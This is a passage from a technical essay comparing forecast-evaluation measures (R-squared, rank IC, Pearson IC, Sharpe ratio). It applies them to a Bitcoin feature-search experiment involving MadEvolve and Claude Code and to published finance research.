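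The ridge penalty is a likely cause. The published code applies it to the features in their raw units. One-minute returns are such small numbers that the penalty shrinks their coefficients heavily, but it has much less effect on features in larger units, such as volume ratios. Adding features can therefore change the forecast scale severalfold even if they contain little new information.

By this calculation, the higher R-squared of MadEvolve's own forecaster may not reflect better prediction. Its forecasts were 4.8 times as large as the old forecaster's, and its R-squared in 2024 was 0.0043, which together imply an ordinary correlation of about 0.066. That is slightly below the old forecaster's 0.077, although the daily rank correlation rose by half. If the estimate is right, R-squared doubled because the forecasts became larger, and only the rank correlation shows better prediction. The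 estimate assumes the published forecast scales are typical of 2024. The same doubt does not apply to Claude Code's features, because the ordinary correlation improved in both years.

### What a search guided by profit would have seen

With the default constants, the old forecaster beat the new one on the test data, which a search never uses. But in 2024, with the same constants, the new forecaster earned 2.5 times as much as the old one and had a higher Sharpe ratio (7.65 against 4.81). A search that scored the two by 2024 profit would have kept the new one.

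The default constants distorted the 2024 comparison. They understated the new forecaster's lead by about three-quarters, at $124,000 compared with $506,000 after retuning. But the new forecaster ranked first both times, and a search that selects the higher score depends mainly on the ranking.

Unsuitable constants cannot fully explain the poor result in 2025 either, because the constants were the same in both years. With the defaults, the new forecaster's profit per day fell 83%, from $565 in 2024 to $98 in the test period, while the old forecaster's fell 27%. The market may have changed in a way that hurt the new forecaster more, or the search may have chosen features that did well in 2024 partly by luck. The constants probably made the new forecaster's drop worse, but most of it remained after retuning, when its daily profit fell 72% and the old one's fell 41%.

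To test the claim about fitness signals directly, a researcher would run two feature searches with equal budgets, one scored by profit under the fixed rule and one by predictive measures, then retune the constants for each winner and compare the test profits. Kvasiuk and colleagues did not run the search scored by profit. They expected it to favour features whose forecasts happened to suit the default constants, but it might have found equally good features. Profit did work as a score when they let the features and the trading rule evolve together. For Claude Code's features, they report profit with the default constants only for the test period, so it is unclear whether a search scored by 2024 profit would have rejected them.

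A convincing comparison would also need several runs of each search. When Claude Code searched over trading code, one run raised test profit by 627%, while another with a slightly different prompt raised it by only 44%.

The experiment shows only that someone who judged either new forecaster by its test profit under the default constants would have discarded features that could earn more after retuning.

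### Profit and risk after retuning

Kvasiuk and colleagues call the $57,000 gap in retuned test profit "the economically relevant comparison". The measures of risk make it less impressive:

| 2025 test, retuned constants | Old forecaster | MadEvolve's forecaster | Claude Code's forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $103,089 | $159,967 | $235,419 |
| Sharpe ratio | 4.15 | 4.15 | 5.27 |
| Largest loss from a peak | $16,782 | $87,866 | $20,146 |

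The old forecaster and MadEvolve's forecaster had the same Sharpe ratio, so they earned the same return per unit of day-to-day risk. To make $160,000, an owner could in principle have kept the old forecaster and made every position 55% larger. The largest loss would then have been about $26,000, less than a third of the loss with MadEvolve's forecaster. Higher impact costs would have taken part of the extra profit, and the position cap would have restricted some trades. This option could not be properly explored in the retuning because the old forecaster's sizing factor was already almost at its limit.

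Retuned profit also depends on the tuning objective. Optuna maximised profit in dollars, with no penalty for risk beyond the cost of market impact. Retuning for the Sharpe ratio might have produced different constants and perhaps a different winner.

Claude Code's forecaster is better evidence that improved features can be worth more after retuning. It earned more than twice as much as the old forecaster, with a higher Sharpe ratio and an only slightly larger maximum loss. Kvasiuk and colleagues suggest that the limits on the number of features and their correlations may explain part of its success.

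### Prices and fills in the simulator

The simulator's prices come from the data vendor Polygon.io, now called Massive, which merges trades from several leading exchanges into a single stream, as Pike (2018) announced in *consolidated realtime crypto feed*. Merging can create patterns that nobody can trade on. Suppose Bitcoin trades at $60,000 on one exchange and $60,030 on another. If the last trade of each minute sometimes comes from one and sometimes from the other, the merged price rises and falls even though neither market has moved. A forecaster can learn to predict the falls. Kvasiuk and colleagues think that artificial structure in the merged data explains why their R-squared values were rather high, and that it may also have contributed to Claude Code's even higher ones.

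The merged prices also affect the fills. The simulator fills a buy order in full once the market falls below the order's price. On a single exchange, this rule would be fairly strict for a small order, because the market cannot trade below a waiting buy order without filling it first. In the merged data, the lowest price may come from a different exchange, so the simulator may fill an order that would not have been filled on its own exchange.

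This affects both retuned systems. With the old forecaster, the orders wait far from the mid price, so a brief drop on one exchange can produce a profitable fill that a trader on another exchange would not have received. With MadEvolve's forecaster, the orders wait six cents from the mid price. Prices on different exchanges can easily differ by more than that, so the simulator may fill a buy order even when the price on the trader's own exchange has risen away from the order.

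Real orders near the mid price fill much less reliably. In *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) tested this with live orders for Binance's Bitcoin perpetual, a futures contract with no expiry date. During one week in February 2024, they submitted 232,897 orders of the smallest permitted size at the best available prices, without using any forecast, and cancelled an order if the market moved away from it. About 55% filled. The chance of a fill ranged from roughly 30% to more than 90%, depending on how many other orders were waiting on each side, and orders more likely to fill tended to have worse returns afterwards. An order in the Bitcoin simulator stays in place for up to a minute, so the simulator's fill rate is not directly comparable.

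Fills are linked to bad returns because of how exchanges work. DeLise (2024) explains in *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill* that a buy order at the best price always fills if the market falls through it. If the market rises, the order fills only when enough sellers arrive first. A trader who uses such orders therefore gets fewer fills when the forecast is right than when it is wrong. In *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection*, Lalor and Swishchuk (2024) ran a simple strategy in a professional trading simulator for one day in each of four US futures markets. Between 66% and 89% of the fills came just before the price moved against the new position. They found that simulations can greatly overstate profits if they treat fills and price changes as independent.

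The Bitcoin simulator connects fills to price changes, but the merged data weaken the connection. The resulting errors may not cancel in a comparison of the two forecasters, because their retuned systems place orders at such different distances from the mid price. Other assumptions are cautious, such as the market impact formula, which is designed to overstate the cost of each trade. Kvasiuk and colleagues describe the set-up as "still far from being realistic" and do not expect the profits to carry over directly to a real exchange.

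Predictive measures don't depend on assumptions about fills, but they use the same merged prices. If a forecaster learns to predict a false reversal, its R-squared and information coefficient rise just as they would for a real one.

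## Rank correlation: what it measures and what it leaves out

The evolved Bitcoin forecaster's rank correlation rose by half, which was the clearest sign that it predicted better than the original. Rank correlation is one form of the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between forecasts and the returns that follow. The other common form, the Pearson IC, uses the values themselves. For n forecasts f and returns r, with averages f̄ and r̄, it is

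IC = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

The rank IC, or Spearman correlation, replaces each forecast and each return with its place in the order before correlating them. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

rank IC = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the rank of forecast i and the rank of return i.

Both measures range from −1 to 1 and are usually small for financial returns. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed and only weakly related, the rank IC is about 95% of the Pearson IC. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) also assumes normality and gives −½log₂(1 − IC²) as the number of bits of information each forecast carries about the return, where IC is the Pearson IC. An IC of 0.05 gives about 0.002 bits and an IC of 0.1 about 0.007, so doubling a small IC roughly quadruples the information.

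### Many assets or many minutes

Stock researchers usually calculate the IC across assets. For each day or month, they correlate the forecasts for all stocks with those stocks' returns, then average the results. Kvasiuk and colleagues had only one asset, so they calculated a rank correlation across the minutes of each day and averaged the daily figures.

The difference matters because only the first calculation matches a trade someone can make. Suppose a model forecasts returns of 1%, 2% and 3% for three stocks, and the actual returns are −3%, −2% and −1%. The IC is 1, although every forecast has the wrong sign. A trader can still earn 2% by buying the third stock and selling the first short, which means borrowing and selling it to profit from a fall.

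Now suppose the same numbers, divided by 100, are forecasts and returns for three separate minutes of Bitcoin trading. The IC is still 1, but a rule that buys on positive forecasts loses money every time. To exploit the ranking, the trader would have to know in the first minute that that minute's forecast would be the lowest of the three.

Daily averaging also hides differences between days. If a fault made every forecast ten times too large on Mondays, it would not change any day's rank IC, but the Bitcoin rule, with its fixed fee threshold, would trade far more on Mondays than on other days.

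### What a change of scale leaves alone

Doubling every forecast, or adding the same amount to each, changes neither form of the IC. The rank IC also stays the same under any other change that preserves the order of the forecasts, such as cubing them.

Rank IC doesn't depend on the scale of the forecasts, which removes one way the downstream constants can distort a comparison. The almost fivefold increase in forecast scale, for example, could not have changed the evolved forecaster's rank IC. A search that uses rank IC therefore neither rewards nor penalizes a candidate for how well its forecast scale suits the old sizing factor.

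Somebody must still rescale the forecasts or retune the constants after the search. The rank IC also has its own assumptions about how people will use the forecasts. It weights every minute equally and scores forecasts over whatever horizon the researcher has chosen.

### From correlation to profit

For some portfolios the Pearson IC is directly proportional to profit. Suppose a trader holds wᵢ dollars of each asset i, and the purchases and short sales add up to zero. The profit is Σwᵢrᵢ. Because the positions sum to zero, a rise or fall that all the assets share cancels out, and

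profit = √Σwᵢ² · √Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² · corr(w, r)

The three factors are the size of the positions, the spread of the returns and the correlation between positions and returns. If each position is proportional to the forecast minus the average forecast, that correlation is the Pearson IC. Nunes (2026), in *Signal Correlation, IC, and PnL Dependence*, stresses this condition. If position limits or an optimiser make the portfolio differ from the forecasts, the forecasts' IC no longer determines the profit.

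Even when this identity holds every day, the average IC can mislead, because profit also depends on how much returns vary. Suppose the spread of returns is 1 on a quiet day and 3 on a volatile one. A forecaster with an IC of 0.2 on the quiet day and 0 on the volatile day averages 0.10. A second forecaster, with an IC of 0 on the quiet day and 0.1 on the volatile day, averages 0.05 but earns 50% more with positions of equal size. Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, conclude that this effect is usually small for risk-adjusted stock returns, because their spread varies little from quarter to quarter. The effect is probably larger for Bitcoin, whose volatility differs widely between days.

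The best-known link between IC and performance is the fundamental law of active management, which Richard Grinold published in 1989:

information ratio = IC × √N

The information ratio is a strategy's average return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. N, called breadth, is the number of independent bets in a year.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. If forecasts and returns are each scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each position equals its forecast, then the average profit per bet is the IC. For a small IC, the standard deviation of that profit is close to 1. Over N independent bets, the expected total profit is N × IC and its standard deviation is about √N. Dividing the first by the second gives IC × √N, which is the law. With an IC of 0.05, 100 bets a year give a ratio of 0.5, and 1,600 bets give a ratio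 of 2.

The law greatly overestimates performance in the Bitcoin experiment. The forecaster with Claude Code's features had a Pearson IC of 0.097 on the test data. A year contains about 52,600 separate ten-minute periods, so if each were an independent bet, the ratio would be about 22. The simulated Sharpe ratio after retuning was 5.27. Fees, market impact and unfilled orders explain some of the gap, and successive bets on one asset are unlikely to be fully independent. Raising N doesn't necessarily raise the ratio, either. *Quant 4.0* (2023) points out that a lower threshold for trading increases the number of bets but can reduce the IC, because weaker signals bring in more false positives.

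The law also treats the IC as constant. Qian and Hua built 60 stock strategies with quarterly data from 1987 to 2003 and set each one's expected risk to 5% a year. The actual risk averaged 7.7% and reached 13.1% for one strategy. They attribute the excess to changes in the IC over time, which is one reason to measure its stability as well as its average.

Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2002), in *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, added a factor for restrictions on the portfolio:

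information ratio = transfer coefficient × IC × √N

The transfer coefficient is the correlation between the positions a manager holds and those the forecasts call for, with both adjusted for risk. It is 1 when the manager's positions are unrestricted. Clarke and colleagues put it between 0.3 and 0.8 in practice, because many funds are not allowed to sell short and limit how much they trade. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation in performance that comes from the success of the forecasts. When the coefficient is 0.3, that share is only 9%, so performance will often be a misleading measure of forecasting skill.

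The transfer coefficient roughly measures how much of a forecast passes through the Bitcoin rule. In a simplified version of the rule that starts every minute without a position and receives normally distributed forecasts, the old forecaster's fee threshold of 1.55 standard deviations gives a coefficient of 0.60, and the new forecaster's threshold of 0.32 gives 0.98. By this measure the default constants suit the new forecaster much better, yet it earned less with them on the test data. The coefficient measures how much of the forecast is lost to restrictions but excludes trading costs, so a rule that trades on every tiny forecast can have a perfect coefficient and lose money on fees.

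In *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2020) argue from simulations that portfolios designed with Grinold's theory are often unreliable because the theory ignores estimation errors and practical constraints.

### Five assets and two forecasters

These formulas use the Pearson IC. Switching to ranks loosens the connection with profit, as a small example shows. Five assets have the returns below, and forecasters D and E each rank them from 1 (lowest expected return) to 5 (highest):

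| Return | Rank from D | Rank from E |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 1 | 2 |
| −1% | 4 | 1 |
| 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 2 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 4 |

D has a rank IC of 0.6 and E has 0.8, but a trader who buys the top-ranked asset and shorts the bottom-ranked one earns 10 percentage points with D and only 2 with E. A search that scored them by rank IC would keep E, the less profitable one.

The reason lies in how the rank IC prices a mistake. When a forecaster swaps two assets, the rank IC changes by

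12 × (distance between predicted ranks) × (distance between actual ranks) / (n(n² − 1))

With five assets, swapping two correctly ordered assets lowers the rank correlation by a tenth of the product of their distances apart in the predicted and actual rankings. D's ranking is perfect except that it swaps the assets that returned −1% and 1%. They are two places apart, so the swap lowers the correlation by 0.4, but the trader holds neither of them. E swaps two pairs of neighbouring assets, and each swap lowers the correlation by 0.1. Both swaps involve an asset with an extreme return, and each costs the trader four percentage points.

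Holding every asset would not reverse the result. If the trader's positions are the ranks minus 3, so that they run from −2 to 2, the profit is 18 with D and 14 with E. The Pearson correlation between the predicted ranks and the returns is 0.79 for D and 0.61 for E, which puts the forecasters in the same order as profit. Profit is proportional to rank IC when the positions are ranks and the returns are evenly spaced. Nunes gives only the first condition, but this example shows that the second is also needed. If the returns were −2%, −1%, 0%, 1% and 2%, the profits would be 6 and 8, in proportion to the rank ICs.

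Real returns are far from evenly spaced, since a few large moves often account for much of the profit. Many portfolios also trade only the top and bottom of the list, but the rank IC gives a swap between 50th and 60th place the same weight as one between first and 11th, provided that the actual ranks are equally far apart. In the simplified calculation, with the old Bitcoin forecaster and default constants, the system placed orders in only 12% of the minutes when it held no position. Ordering the other 88% better would raise the rank IC without producing any extra orders from that state.

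Ignoring size does protect the measure from outliers and faulty data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, whose work on stock ranking appears below, found a false one-day return of 25,733% in their US data, created by joining a bankrupt company's prices to its successor's. The error distorted the average returns of all their models. In a rank IC, it would at most have moved one stock to the top of one day's list.

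### Training a model on rank IC

If the rank IC is the goal, we can train a model to maximise it directly instead of minimising squared error. But small changes in a forecast usually leave the order unchanged, so the rank IC provides no gradient, which a learning algorithm needs to determine which way to adjust the model. Lin, Su and Yang (2026), in *LambdaRankIC*, get round this by taking pairs of assets, raising the forecast of the one with the higher return and lowering the other. The adjustment is stronger when swapping their predicted ranks would change the rank IC more, according to the formula above. They built this method into XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

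Lin and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 100 features, 500 stocks and frequent extreme returns. They compared it with XGBoost trained on squared error and with XGBoost trained on NDCG, a measure from web search that cares most about the top of a list. The figures are the best rank ICs that each method reached on the test data:

| Signal variance relative to noise | Rank IC training | Squared error | NDCG |
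|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.670 |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.647 | 0.517 |
| 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.248 | 0.238 |

Training on the rank IC did better only when the signal was weak, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it did better in all settings. They suggest that more training might have closed the gap. This is plausible for the strongest signal, where the method was still improving when training ended, but with the middle signal it had already peaked about two-thirds of the way through.

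The weak-signal simulations are the relevant ones for finance, although their signal is probably still stronger than in real returns. A perfect model could explain about 9% of the variance in these simulations, whereas Lin and colleagues cite about 0.5% for the best models of monthly stock returns. The simulations suggest that ranks help most when extreme noise would otherwise dominate the fit.

They then used 94 characteristics of US companies to predict monthly returns, with data from 1964 to 2024. Each model's portfolio bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold the lowest tenth short, giving larger companies more weight:

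| Training method | Rank IC | Monthly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.047 | 0.97% | 0.74 |
| XGBoost, squared error | 0.042 | 1.25% | 0.70 |
| Neural network, squared error | 0.043 | 1.08% | 0.83 |
| XGBoost, all pairs weighted equally | 0.083 | 1.42% | 0.57 |
| XGBoost, NDCG | 0.086 | 1.20% | 0.50 |
| XGBoost, rank IC | 0.115 | 2.22% | 0.92 |

The method trained on rank IC came first in all three columns. This is good evidence that rank IC can be a useful target, at least for ranking many stocks against one another. Lin and colleagues mention ranking one asset's returns across time, as the Bitcoin experiment does, only as a future extension.

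The two other ranking methods in the table, however, had about twice the rank IC of the regressions but lower Sharpe ratios, because their portfolios were much more volatile. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between IC and Sharpe ratio is only 0.03. This may be because the IC counts every stock equally while the portfolios favour large companies, so ranking small companies well improves the IC more than it improves profit.

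The comparison also changes both the method and the data it learns from. The regressions were trained on raw returns, which include extreme values and the movement of the whole market, while the ranking methods were trained only on the order of returns within each month. Training a regression on each month's ranks would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking methods and how much from discarding that noise.

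### The lowest IC and the highest Sharpe ratio

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a sharper disagreement in *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, which checks their earlier claim that a small quantum circuit improves a neural network that ranks 2,000 Tokyo stocks. As part of the check, they scored the saved forecasts of nine models from the earlier work over 241 trading days instead of the original 22. Each day the portfolio bought the 200 top-ranked stocks and sold short the 200 lowest-ranked.

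The model with the lowest average rank IC, 0.0016, had the highest Sharpe ratio, 1.80 before costs. The model with the highest rank IC, 0.0148, had a Sharpe ratio of −0.43. Three of the four models with rank ICs statistically distinguishable from zero lost money.

The rank correlation between IC and Sharpe ratio across all nine models is −0.17, which is closer to no relationship than to a reversal, so Chen and colleagues overstate the pattern when they call the two rankings "close to opposed". For example, the model with the second-lowest IC had the worst Sharpe ratio. The winner's Sharpe ratio is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 3.79. The earlier work had adjusted prices for share splits in the wrong direction, which creates hundreds of false price jumps that may have affected the profits more than the ranks.

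Chen and colleagues' new experiments on 2,000 US stocks point to a more specific cause. All nine models had a positive average rank IC but lost money before costs. When the researchers sorted the stocks into tenths by forecast, average returns tended to fall as the forecasts rose. A model can have a positive rank IC and still lose money if it ranks the broad middle of the list slightly better than chance but gets the extremes wrong, because this portfolio trades only the extremes. The ICs were too small to distinguish from zero, so the US results show how such a conflict can arise but don't establish that these models had real skill in the middle.

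Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the average return of each tenth alongside the IC. This takes little effort, needs no trading simulator, and would have revealed the problem with forecaster E above. To use it, the owner has to know which part of the list the system will trade.

### Costs and the life of a forecast

A rank IC compares forecasts with returns one period at a time, so it does not measure how much the forecasts change between periods. Two models can have the same rank IC every day while one keeps roughly the same stocks at the top and the other replaces most of them. In the Tokyo experiments, one model replaced 34% of each side of the portfolio per day and another replaced 72%. The best of the rescored models replaced 24% a day, and a cost of 0.074% on each purchase and later sale would have eliminated its profit.

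Smerlak (2026), in *Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals*, works out how much this can matter in theory. The model considers forecasts that are equally strong at any given moment but fade at different speeds. A trader chooses positions to maximise expected gains minus a penalty for risk and a cost that grows with the square of the trading speed. Without the trading cost, all these forecasts have the same value, because the trader can adjust the position instantly. With the cost, a forecast that fades at rate θ keeps only a share

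(b / (θ + b))²

of that value. Here b is the speed at which the best strategy moves toward its target position, and it is higher when risk matters more relative to trading costs.

Suppose b is 1 per hour, so the strategy closes about 63% of the gap to a fixed target in an hour. A forecast that loses half its strength in seven hours keeps 83% of its value. One that loses half in about four minutes keeps 0.8%, because most of the predicted move is over before the trader can build a position. The slow forecast is therefore worth about 100 times as much, but if both were scored against ten-minute returns, its IC would be only about twice that of the fast one.

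For ordinary holdings such as shares or Bitcoin, the slower signal has the higher value in all the cases Smerlak considers. Smerlak also studies positions that shrink by themselves, such as some options portfolios near expiry. Maintaining such a position on a slow signal requires constant repurchases, and in one of the models an intermediate speed has the highest value.

The costs in this theory differ from the fixed fee in the Bitcoin simulator, so the percentages do not apply there. The underlying problem still applies, because Kvasiuk and colleagues suspected that their evolved forecasts lose their value quickly. Ten-minute rank IC does not reward a forecast for still being useful an hour later. The search could penalize turnover or score returns after costs, but either change requires an assumption about how the system will trade.

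## Out-of-sample R-squared: accuracy of size as well as direction

Unlike rank correlation, out-of-sample R-squared depends on the size of the forecasts, because it compares each one with the return that followed. For forecasts f, returns r and the forecasts b of a simple benchmark, it is

R² = 1 − Σ(r − f)² / Σ(r − b)²

The sums cover data not used to fit the model. Perfect forecasts score 1. Forecasts worse than the benchmark score below zero, with no lower limit.

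### Zero or the historical average

Two benchmarks are common. *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) uses the average of all earlier stock returns, updated every month. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts the returns of 17 US industry portfolios, uses zero. According to the 2025 paper, historical averages are noisy and often less accurate than a forecast of zero.

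Whether zero or the historical average is harder to beat depends on the length of the history. If returns are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a forecast of zero has an expected squared error of σ² + μ². The average of T past returns has an expected squared error of σ² + σ²/T, so it beats zero only if T is greater than (σ/μ)². Campbell and Thompson put the monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 at 0.108, and at that ratio the average needs about 86 months of data to match zero. An average over many decades is therefore harder to beat than zero, and an average over the last 12 months is much easier.

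With a zero benchmark, a forecast also scores higher just for reflecting that stocks tend to rise. Forecasting the correct long-run average every month would give an R-squared of about 0.012 against zero and 0 against that average. The R-squared of 0.049 that Capponi and colleagues report is therefore not comparable with one measured against the historical average.

For ten-minute Bitcoin returns, the choice of benchmark hardly matters. Even if the price doubled in a year, the average ten-minute return would be only 0.0013%, and forecasting that average correctly would add about 0.00004 to R-squared. Kvasiuk and colleagues describe their measure as a "no-intercept" R-squared, which normally means the benchmark is zero.

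The benchmark also does not affect which candidate wins a search on one set of returns. Every candidate has the same denominator, so the one with the smallest squared error wins under either benchmark. Changing the benchmark can change the ranking if the score averages R-squared over several assets or periods, because each has its own denominator. The benchmark matters most when someone takes a positive R-squared as proof that a forecaster is useful, or a negative one as proof that it is useless.

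### How forecast scale enters the score

The earlier estimates of forecast scale in the Bitcoin experiment used a short formula, which follows directly from the definition. Suppose forecasts and returns both average zero and the benchmark is zero. Expanding the squared error gives

Σ(r − f)² = Σr² − 2Σrf + Σf²

Dividing by Σr² turns the last term into x², where x is the forecast scale divided by the standard deviation of returns. The middle term becomes 2ρx, where ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Therefore

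R² = 2ρx − x² = ρ² − (x − ρ)²

The highest R-squared that a given correlation allows is ρ², and (x − ρ)² is the loss from having the wrong scale. With a correlation of 0.05, the results are:

| Forecast scale ÷ standard deviation of returns | R-squared | Average return after a forecast of 0.10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.10% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.05% |
| 0.15 | −0.0075 | 0.033% |

The last column assumes that average returns rise in proportion to the forecast.

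A rule that buys a fixed amount after a positive forecast and sells the same amount after a negative one makes identical trades in all three rows, so it earns the same profit in each. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed, it picks the right direction 51.6% of the time. A search scored by R-squared would keep the first forecaster and discard the third, although their forecasts contain the same information.

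For other rules, the difference affects profit. Suppose a trade costs 0.05% and the rule trades whenever the forecast exceeds that cost. After a forecast of 0.10%, the trader makes money on average in the first row, breaks even in the second and loses money in the third.

R-squared penalises forecasts that are too large more than forecasts that are too small by the same factor. Forecasts half the right size earn three-quarters of the maximum score, while forecasts twice the right size score zero.

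The formula has the same form as the profit of the simple trading rule with squared costs when both of the rule's constants are 1. Scoring by R-squared instead of profit therefore removes the Bitcoin system's constants but adds the fixed assumption that the user takes every forecast at face value. In the earlier notation, ρ² corresponds to the potential profit V\*, and (x − ρ)² to the loss L from unsuitable constants.

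### How much of the Bitcoin gain came from scale

In Claude Code's search for Bitcoin features, R-squared on the 2024 validation data rose fivefold, but the correlation between forecasts and returns rose by only 36%:

| 2024 | Old forecaster | Claude Code's forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.0021 | 0.0105 |
| Correlation | 0.077 | 0.105 |
| Highest R-squared at that correlation | 0.0059 | 0.0110 |
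| Implied forecast scale ÷ standard deviation of returns | 0.015 | 0.082 |

The first two rows come from Kvasiuk and colleagues, and the formula gives the other two. The 2025 test figures imply that the scale rose by a factor of 5.3, close to the 5.4 for 2024, so the formula fits both periods well.

Multiplying every old forecast by about five would have raised the old forecaster's R-squared from 0.0021 to 0.0059, a factor of 2.8, without adding any information. The better correlation accounts for a further factor of about 1.9, and a small remaining error in the new forecaster's scale lowers the result by 5%. Measured in factors, scale accounts for more than half of the fivefold gain. Measured in R-squared points, it accounts for 0.0038 of the 0.0084 gain, or about 45%.

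These shares depend on the order of the steps. If the correlation improves first and the scale stays the same, R-squared rises only from 0.0021 to 0.0029. Correcting the scale then accounts for about 90% of the gain in points. Better correlation raises R-squared only slightly until the scale is roughly right.

A rough calculation supports the earlier explanation that the ridge penalty made the old forecasts too small. With a single feature z, ridge regression keeps a share

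Σz² / (Σz² + penalty)

of the ordinary regression coefficient. The penalty in the published code is 0.5, and the training data cover about 1.05 million minutes. If one-minute returns have a standard deviation of about 0.067%, their squares add up to about 0.47, so the penalty roughly halves the coefficient. The other two features in the code are averages of recent returns, which vary less. On their own, they would lose about 84% and 91% of their coefficients. Forecasts at a fifth of their proper size are about what this penalty would produce.

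Writing the returns in percent instead of fractions would have removed the problem, because it multiplies Σz² by 10,000 and makes the penalty negligible. If the code is a fair guide to the full system, that edit alone would have nearly tripled R-squared. A search scored by R-squared can find such an edit by accident and score it as a major improvement. Scoring candidates by the squared correlation would have shown a gain of 1.9 times instead of five. However, the squared correlation does not depend on the size of the forecasts, which the Bitcoin rule compares with the fee threshold.

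The formula gave an estimated correlation of about 0.066 for MadEvolve's features, compared with 0.077 for the old three-feature forecaster. If that estimate is right, the old forecaster would have had the higher R-squared after a simple rescaling, at 0.0059 compared with 0.0043.

Kvasiuk and colleagues do not report that correlation, and the estimate also assumes that the published forecast scales refer to ten-minute forecasts. The figures support this assumption, since they imply that ten-minute returns have a standard deviation of 0.21%, or just under 50% a year, which is plausible for Bitcoin. The conclusion would also hold if the published ratio of the new forecasts' size to the old ones', 4.8, were somewhat wrong. With an R-squared of 0.0043, the new forecaster's correlation would reach 0.077 only if that ratio were at most 2.4 or at least 7.8.

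A lower ordinary correlation is compatible with the large rise in the daily rank IC, because the ordinary correlation pools the whole year and gives large returns more weight, whereas the average daily rank IC counts every day equally. The new features may have improved forecasts in typical minutes but made them slightly worse for large moves. After retuning, MadEvolve's forecaster only matched the old one's Sharpe ratio, while Claude Code's exceeded it. These results fit the ordinary correlations better than the R-squared figures, but two forecasters are too few to establish a pattern.

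### Why a tiny R-squared can be valuable

All of these values are close to zero. Campbell and Thompson showed why investors should judge R-squared differently from people in most fields, where a model that explained 1% of the variance would be of little use.

They considered an investor who divides money between stocks and a risk-free asset, and who values a higher average return but dislikes variance. The best share to hold in stocks is the expected excess return divided by γ times the variance, where γ measures the dislike of risk. An investor with no forecast holds a constant share and earns an average excess return of S²/γ, where S is the Sharpe ratio of stocks. An investor with a correctly scaled forecast holds more when the forecast is high and less when it is low. The average excess return then rises to

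(S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²))

When both S² and R² are small, the proportional gain is about R²/S², so the right benchmark for R-squared is the squared Sharpe ratio, S², rather than 1.

For monthly US stock returns, S² is about 1.2%. One of Campbell and Thompson's predictors, average earnings over ten years divided by the current share price, had an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.43%, enough to raise the average excess return by 36%. For an investor with γ equal to 3, the increase is about 1.7 percentage points a year. Part of it is compensation for taking more risk, so they also estimated what this investor would pay for the forecast, which was often half a percentage point a year or more, before trading costs.

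Their results also show how much the conversion from predictor to forecast matters. Goyal and Welch had argued that well-known predictors forecast stock returns worse than the historical average does. Campbell and Thompson took several of the same kinds of predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, and set the regression's intercept and slope from a simple theory instead of estimating them. This gave forecasts with a better level and size from the same predictors. The monthly R-squared ranged from 0.24% to 0.97%, compared with −0.66% to 0.32% for the unrestricted estimates.

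Capponi and colleagues also found that a small gain in R-squared can accompany better investment results. Their method chooses both the model's complexity and how much past data to use. Compared with the best method using a fixed amount of data, it raised R-squared by 14% and the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.30 to 0.33.

Campbell and Thompson's comparison fails at very short horizons. An asset with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has a squared ratio of only 0.000019 over ten minutes. The old Bitcoin forecaster's R-squared of 0.0021 is about 110 times as large, which would imply a more than hundredfold increase in return. Trading costs rule this out, because even a correctly scaled forecast one standard deviation from zero would predict a move of only 0.016%, about the same as the 0.015% fee on a single trade. Campbell and Thompson warned that a large R-squared in stock returns would be "too profitable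 to believe", and that investors should suspect that such a regression is spurious.

### Negative R-squared and positive returns

In the formula, R-squared is negative whenever the forecast scale is more than twice what the correlation justifies. A trader whose positions are proportional to the forecasts would still have a positive Sharpe ratio before costs, because that ratio does not depend on scale. A dispute about very large models centres on this combination of a negative R-squared and a positive Sharpe ratio.

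In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued that models with more parameters than observations predict stock returns better than simple ones. They proved that, under their assumptions, both R-squared and the Sharpe ratio generally rise with the number of parameters. Their best-known application starts with 15 variables, including interest rates and dividend yields, and converts them into 12,000 random Fourier features, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the variables. Every month, a regression on these features, trained on only the previous 12 months, forecasts the next month's return. The forecasts had negative R-squared, but portfolios that followed them performed well.

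Estimation error alone can make out-of-sample R-squared negative, even when a predictor is useful. In *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, Guo and Wachter (2026) derive a rule of thumb for regressions with one predictor: the expected out-of-sample R-squared is the true R-squared minus 1/t, where t is the number of periods used for estimation. With 500 months of data, 1/t is 0.20%. They estimate that the true monthly R-squared of typical stock market predictors is about 0.14%, so the expected out-of-sample R-squared is negative.

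To avoid the penalty, they built portfolios that use only the level of a predictor and the direction in which it has worked so far, without estimating the size of the return. Slightly more than half of the 46 predictors they tested had a negative out-of-sample R-squared, but the portfolios still earned significantly positive average returns after adjustment for market exposure. These returns were no longer statistically significant after other researchers had published the predictors.

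This penalty matters less with minute-by-minute data. The Bitcoin training set contains about 105,000 separate ten-minute periods, so the rule of thumb gives a penalty of about 0.00001 for one coefficient.

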